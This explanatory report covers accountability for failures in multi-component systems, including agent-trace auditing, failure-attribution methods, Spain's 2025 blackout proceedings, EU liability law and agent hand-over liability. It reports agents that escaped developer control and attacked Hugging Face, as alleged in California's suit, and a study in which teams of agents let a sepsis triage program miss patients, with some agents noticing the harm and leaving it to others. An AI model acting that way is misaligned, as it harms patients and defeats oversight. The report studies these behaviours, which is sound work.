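Human annotators in Who&When attributed 4 of those 25 failures to the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and 21 to another agent, usually the one that browses the web. The agents may well have made the labeled mistakes. But the labels have no category for the surrounding program, so a method that overlooks the program's part in the failure can still get a perfect score.

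### How reliable the annotation is

Anthropic's language model Claude annotated the traces in the 95-run study. A separate instance read each complete trace and filled in 38 fields according to written instructions. Wang and colleagues first tried the instructions on 20 traces, found 14 points where the categories did not fit, and revised them.

They ran a program to confirm that each record used the permitted categories, and they required every claim about a step to cite a particular place in the trace so that readers could check it. They then compared the results with the human labels for the 88 Who&When runs. The model chose the human-labeled step in 40 runs and a step at most one away in 52.

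The human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the earliest relevant fault, so exact agreement is not the right standard. Claude chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs, which is consistent with that difference. It chose a later step in 11 runs, which Wang and colleagues examined by hand. In most of these, the agents had repaired the error that the human label marked, and a different fault caused the failure.

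No human annotated the same runs with the same instructions, though that would have been a stronger check. The fault categories, such as bad decision or fabrication, are the least certain part. The sample was not random and left out the longest traces. The count of filter crashes is more reliable because it came from a plain text search rather than Claude's judgement.

### How well programs assign blame

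Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have developed programs that name the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When dataset, reported that language models did better than random guessing but named the right step in only 25.5% of the algorithm-generated runs and 12.3% of the hand-crafted ones.

Newer methods do much better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works backwards through hand-offs and recurring details, such as a number or a name. A language model then reads the connected steps in detail, with a short outline of the rest. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar accuracy without giving the model the task's correct answer, which CoLFA receives on this benchmark.

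The table also includes RAFFLES, an older method that Luo and colleagues reran, and the best result from always naming the first step or always naming the last.

| Method and model | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.2% |
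| Adaptive influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Always the first or last step | – | 16% | – | 12% |

Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may act many times. The hand-crafted runs are harder than the algorithm-generated ones, partly because they average 52 steps rather than 9. There are only 58 hand-crafted runs, so the difference between 32.8% and 36.2% is two runs.

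Accuracy falls further on longer traces. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, which has 1,140 traces averaging 156 steps, without giving it the correct answers. It identified the exact step in at most 23.6% of the traces and came within five steps in 36.2%. Auditors can use these programs to help decide where to start reading, but the programs are wrong too often to establish what caused a failure.

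The fixed guesses in the last row come from Naagarajan and Streif (2026). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* shows that a score can look good because the labels tend to fall in the same place. In some sets of customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Current methods clearly beat such guesses on Who&When, but the 12.3% reported in the paper that introduced Who&When was about the same as the score from always naming the last step.

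The labels in Who&When are uncertain. According to *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), Who&When defines the decisive step as one whose correction would turn failure into success, but its annotators identified that step by reading logs rather than by rerunning the task.

Naagarajan and Streif made such a check on simulated customer-service tasks, where a program can determine after each action whether the goal is still reachable. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. The share of failures with such a step varied from 0% to 87% across the agents and benchmarks they examined. In another collection, 81% of the traces contained more than one error. A failure may therefore have no single decisive step.

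*CARE* handles this more cautiously. Where possible, its developers rerun a failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If the reruns do not isolate a cause, they record "multi-cause" or "unknown". These labels are less convenient than a single cause, but they keep the developers from retraining a model when a broken tool caused the failure.

### When no auditor can see every part

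Several companies may own parts of one pipeline. In the Magentic-One crashes, the provider's records would show a rejected request, and the surrounding program's records would show a final answer. An auditor would need both sets of records to see that the answer followed the rejection and that no agent had written it.

When components have separate owners, the owners can also miss interactions that each would have found within its own software. In the customer-support example, suppose one company supplies the model and another writes the review rule. Each tests its change against the other's current version and measures 3% errors. If both release their changes in the same week, customers get a combination that neither company has tested, with 7% errors. The companies could prevent this by testing planned releases together. If they also keep the old versions available, an auditor can run all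 four combinations after a failure.

Component owners can make their records easier to combine without publishing them. If every component passes on the same request number, an auditor can match entries from different companies. The companies can also exchange cryptographic hashes of their records when they create them. These hashes reveal nothing useful about long, varied content, but an auditor can use them to detect later changes to the records. The auditor still needs access to the records themselves, and whether an owner has to provide it depends on contracts and the law.

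A tester without inside access can still send inputs to a pipeline and measure the outputs. Lukassen and colleagues' software can test a pipeline this way, losing only its measurements of each stage's time and cost. To measure interactions between components, however, the tester must be able to choose which versions of them run. If the owners don't allow this, the tester can vary only the inputs.

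NIST notes that the usual measures of how much code a test has exercised do not apply to many learned components. It suggests measuring how many combinations of input conditions the tests have covered, which an outsider can do. For a car, the conditions might be rain, darkness and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

Outside tests can also reveal that a pipeline treats people unequally without identifying the source of the inequality. A tester could create pairs of user profiles that differ only in gender and count the job advertisements that each receives. Dwork and Ilvento cite a 2015 study in which Datta and colleagues documented gender differences in online advertising but could not determine whether the advertisers, the platform or competition between advertisers had caused them.

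A clean result is weaker evidence than a failure. If a tester runs 300 independent cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to cases like those tested and to the component versions running at the time. Because an owner may change a component without notice, the tester should repeat a fixed set of cases throughout the test. If the results of these cases shift, the pipeline has probably changed, and figures from before and after the shift are not comparable.

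## Responsibility for what the components do together

An audit can trace the customer-support errors to changes made by two companies, but this does not settle who should be held responsible for the errors, because each change reduced errors when made alone.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it, even with a full record of what everyone did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials.

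Suppose a company sells a home-automation kit that contains an energy-saving controller from one supplier and a window controller from another. On a freezing night, the energy-saving controller turns the heating off because the flat is empty, and the window controller opens a window to clear damp air. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing €6,000 of water damage. Both controllers met their specifications, but the pipe would have survived if the heating had stayed on or the window had stayed closed.

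Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without a party's action. Here the harm required both the heating command and the window command, so each is a cause of the entire loss. This test does not determine how to divide the €6,000 between them.

In other cases, asking the same question clears everyone. Suppose a grid can survive the sudden loss of 900 MW, and three plants wrongly disconnect, each removing 500 MW. Any two of these losses are enough to cause a blackout, so it would have happened without plant A's mistake, and A's owner can say so in court. The owners of B and C can say the same, although there would have been no blackout if all three plants had stayed connected.

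There are four main answers to the problem:

- Blame whoever broke a rule.
- Hold the operator or integrator, the party that put the components together, answerable for the whole.
- Share liability among the suppliers.
- Treat the harm as a failure of design and regulation, and change the rules.

These can be combined, and all four have appeared in Spain since the blackout of April 2025.

### Spain's proceedings over the blackout

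ENTSO-E's expert panel named many interacting factors and blamed no single company. But Spain's National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC), which regulates the energy sector, can fine companies that broke the sector's rules.

The CNMC opened its first cases on 17 April 2026. According to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026), one was against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and 19 concerned power plants belonging to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol. A week later the CNMC opened 15 more. According to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* (2026), these concerned days or periods other than the day of the blackout, and 11 involved Endesa.

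Irigoyen (2026) reports in *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* that more than 100 case files were public by June. The possible fines came to €558 million, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026).

As of 3 December 2026, companies had not yet received the first proposed fines. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC had worked out the amounts and was preparing to send them. The fines are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Some cases that began as serious may end as minor. Only three cases are classed as "very serious", and they involve Red Eléctrica's parent company, Iberdrola and a nuclear operator.

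The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The time limit is nine to eighteen months, depending on how serious the alleged breach is, so the case against the grid operator could run until about October 2027.

### Why a breach is not the same as a cause

In its statement of 24 April, the CNMC (2026) said that the suspected breaches do not by themselves show that a company caused the blackout, because the event had many causes. A plant could also have broken a rule without contributing to the blackout, for example by supplying too little voltage control on some other day. The load-shedding relays followed their rules on 28 April but probably sped up the collapse.

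A regulator looking for breaches has an easier task than a court dividing up the damage, because it can compare each plant's behaviour with a written standard without reconstructing the cascade. Such checks give companies a reason to comply before anything goes wrong. In the three-plant example, the regulator could fine all three owners even though none of their mistakes was necessary for the blackout.

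But no one can be fined for harm that occurs when everyone follows the rules. Fines also depend more on the seriousness of the breach than on the size of the damage. A €600,000 fine would be half a per cent of what one company, Repsol, is claiming for its losses, and the money would not go to the people who lost power.

The CNMC has therefore kept its work on the rules separate from the sanctioning proceedings. In March 2026 it approved a report proposing improvements to the technical, operating and regulatory rules (CNMC, 2026). At a hearing in April, it told Spain's parliament that the report was advisory and that the proceedings would deal with breaches (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). This separation lets an engineer point out a bad rule without accusing anybody who followed it.

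A later CNMC report on how the grid was restarted gives a small example of the problem of many hands. The grid has to restart from power stations that can start without outside electricity. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that some of the stations in the restart plans were unavailable when operators needed them. The CNMC still considered the recovery "swift and effective" but noted that nobody had fully tested the process.

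It asked Red Eléctrica to prevent overlaps in scheduled outages that could leave too few of these stations available. Each station's owner may have a good reason for its maintenance date, but only someone with all the dates can see a dangerous overlap. This is a strong argument for making one party responsible for the combined outages, whether or not any owner has broken a rule.

The companies disagree about how far that argument applies. According to Ara, Endesa and Iberdrola told a Senate inquiry that Red Eléctrica had planned badly and reacted too slowly. Red Eléctrica blames the power plants. A coordinator can reasonably answer for how it combined the components, but it has to rely on the owners' reports of what each component will do.

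### Claims for compensation

When the grid failed, the oil company Repsol's refineries in Galicia, Tarragona and Puertollano and its subsidiary Petronor's refinery near Bilbao switched to emergency operation, which damaged equipment. In October 2026, Repsol sued the sites' electricity suppliers, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Endesa, for a total of €120 million. It also named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable, according to Irigoyen.

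A customer with a supply contract can base its claim on the failure to deliver electricity, and may not have to prove which plant disconnected first or why. In an earlier case of this kind, a court ordered Iberdrola to pay Petronor €17.88 million.

The disadvantage is that a supplier may have to pay for a failure that began in someone else's equipment and then try to recover the money from others. Many insurers have filed claims against Red Eléctrica as well, and people in the industry expect the litigation to take more than two years. Repsol is both a claimant and a possible contributor, because its power plants are among those the CNMC is investigating.

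### How the NTSB divided the causes of the Uber crash

In the United States, the law keeps accident investigation away from disputes over blame. The NTSB does not assign fault, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Its investigators can therefore list a cause without deciding who should pay. For the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, the list was:

| Party | Role in the crash | Finding |
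|---|---|---|
| The operator in the driver's seat | Probable cause | She was looking at her phone and did not monitor the road or the automated system |
| Uber | Contributing | Poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little done about automation complacency |
| The pedestrian | Contributing | She crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired |
| Arizona's transportation department | Contributing | It did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently |

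Automation complacency is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of it. Uber had made the operator responsible for emergencies that its software could not handle, but had not done enough to keep the operator alert. That failure was one of the contributing causes, and it partly led to the probable cause, the operator's distraction.

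The NTSB attributed all of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities, because these bodies could change how companies test self-driving cars.

Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected a clear duty, but punishing her does not change an arrangement in which the next operator is likely to become distracted too. In automated systems, blaming whoever broke a rule tends to mean blaming the person at the end of the pipeline, who often has the simplest rule to break.

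### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

Claimants under the new rules have to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, whether it is built into a device or delivered over the internet. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, lost data or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. Repsol is a company, so it could not have used the directive, whatever the date of the blackout.

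Suppose the burst pipe happens in 2028, in a flat with a kit sold in 2027. The directive would apply as follows:

- **The kit's maker** is liable if the kit is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court considers the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it.
- **The supplier of a controller** is liable if the controller was defective and made the kit defective. It has a defence if the defect came from the kit's design or from the kit maker's instructions.
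- **The resident** can claim the full €6,000 from any company that is liable. That company can then seek a contribution from the others under national law, unless it has agreed to waive this right against a small software supplier.

If the only fault was in the kit's design, which failed to stop the two controllers from acting together, the kit's maker will probably bear the loss alone. This puts the cost on the company best placed to test the combination. If one controller was also defective, the resident does not have to work out how much of the damage it caused, because the companies have to settle that among themselves.

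Responsibility is less clear if the resident buys the two controllers separately and connects them. No company has made a kit, so the resident has to show that at least one controller was defective by itself. A court can still ask whether that controller's maker should have foreseen an open window. An open window is easy for the maker of a heating controller to foresee, but an implicit conflict would be harder.

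The directive also helps with evidence, which is often what a claimant in a case of many hands lacks. Once the resident has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
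- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the resident only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes that the defect or link exists, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

These rules cannot produce a record that no company kept. If the energy-saving controller stored its own commands but neither supplier stored the state of the window, disclosure would give the court records of only half the interaction. The presumptions partly make up for this by shifting more of the risk of an unexplained failure to a company that could have explained it.

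### Duties along the supply chain under the AI Act

Product liability applies after damage occurs. The EU's AI Act instead assigns duties beforehand, mainly to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and to the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating.

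The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs to meet its own obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Deployers must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

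A company can also become the provider of a system it did not build. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes it substantially, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Someone who adapts a general office assistant to control part of a power grid could not pass the responsibility back to the assistant's developer.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to inform the companies that build on those models.

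The written agreements could have prevented some of the failures described in earlier sections, because they require a supplier to explain what its component needs from the others. But the act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. It would therefore not cover the relays that disconnected Spain's power plants or the DynamoDB Enactors, even though both failed in combination with other components. The Product Liability Directive does not exclude such software.

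### When agents choose their own suppliers

Both EU laws work best when a person has decided which components to combine. But an AI agent may choose other companies' agents while it works. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a case in which company X's agent passes a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and the interaction among the three causes harm. No person chose the combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know that the others took part.

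She explains why established legal ideas fit badly. Under the law on component parts, a court looks for the company that assembled the product, but here an agent assembled it. An employer is responsible for what its employees do with its authority, but that authority becomes hard to trace after several hand-overs. A court can divide liability among several wrongdoers only if it has some evidence of what each contributed.

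California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If three companies are involved, each can still argue that another company's agent was at fault.

Anita Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between three ways of allocating the loss. Suppose the loss is $90,000 and a court finds X 30% at fault, Y 60% and Z 10%. Y is bankrupt, and X's agent directed the others. The table assumes that X and Z share any joint payment in proportion to their fault.

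| Rule | X pays | Z pays | Victim receives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each company pays only its own share | $27,000 | $9,000 | $36,000 |
| Each company is liable for the whole | $67,500 | $22,500 | $90,000 |
| The directing agent's developer pays unless it proves otherwise | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |

Paying by share seems fairest to the companies, but it leaves the victim with the loss from Y's bankruptcy. This rule also depends most on the percentages, which nobody can calculate well without a record of the hand-overs. Making each company liable for the whole loss protects the victim, though Z pays two and a half times its share. The last rule gives X a strong reason to check which agents its agent may call. That rule is a sensible default when X could have restricted that choice, but it is harsh if Y gave false information about its agent.

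A court needs evidence whichever rule applies. Anita Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a standard way to verify an agent's identity and a log entry at every hand-over between agents, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Her comparison with other automated systems, such as electronic trading, suggests that companies rarely manage to reconstruct the sequence of hand-overs afterwards.

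### California's suit against OpenAI

One company was running all of the hundreds of agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform for two and a half days. The suit concerns how OpenAI developed, tested and monitored the agents, and does not depend on working out what each one contributed.

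The state relies on two general laws. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public.

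California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of money improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations. Its complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the reports that OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

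No court has ruled on these allegations. When an operator is answerable for the whole system, as OpenAI is here, it cannot blame another supplier's component, so the dispute is over whether its precautions were adequate by the standards of the time. If every laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the others, or the whole industry may need stricter rules.

### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

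An operator responsible for a team of agents also needs at least one of them to look after the combined result. People in groups often leave a problem for someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this too. It built on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams of well-behaved agents can behave worse than a single agent.

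One of the tasks was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, sending a patient home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could meet both the budget and the safety goal, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. The budget paid for 14 treatments, enough for at most half of the sepsis cases, while the safety goal required at least 27.

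In the single-agent version, one agent wrote the whole program. In the basic team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The coders could not message one another. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model, and most arrangements ran about 30 times with each of five models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Teams did not consistently do worse with more capable models, however. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a model working alone, or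 for a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to what a team will do.

### How much of the gap diffusion explains

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for diffusion of responsibility by having a language model read the record of every sepsis run. The model judged whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that the program would harm patients and, if so, whether any tried to fix it. All three happened less often in the basic teams than with a single agent. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to others.

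They then compared the arrangements before and after adjusting for these three behaviours. If a gain shrinks after the adjustment, the behaviours statistically account for part of it. The figures combine all five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Gain left after the adjustment | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
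| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The 84% figure is strong evidence that the agents' failure to test and repair the whole program mattered, but it is not an exact measure of the effect, because nobody randomly assigned which runs would include a test. The model that labelled the records also had access to each program's performance results, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

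### The effect of naming a safety lead

The comparison between arrangements is better evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues chose the arrangements themselves. The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the finished program's safety and allowed it to change any file, including the other coders'.

On the sepsis task, adding a safety lead was more reliable than any other single change, though its effect was uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, apparently because each could still easily leave it to the others. Sending all safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap either, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

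The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out, before work began, what the finished system had to achieve. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it probably made each coder more cautious in its own part. On the news task, the combination brought most models to within a few points of the single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

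The same idea also worked for writing proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with things like avoiding sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics ratings, assigned by another language model, above those of a single agent. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to close.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard for the team. A hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases, and any gain in safety here increased the cost. The coders in the basic team also had a defensible reason to stay within their own parts, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do harm.

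A safety lead's authority matters as well as its title. Within one company's team, the manager could let the lead edit every file. In a pipeline with several owners, the lead can ask another company to change its component, but can insist only if a contract or regulator gives the lead that power.
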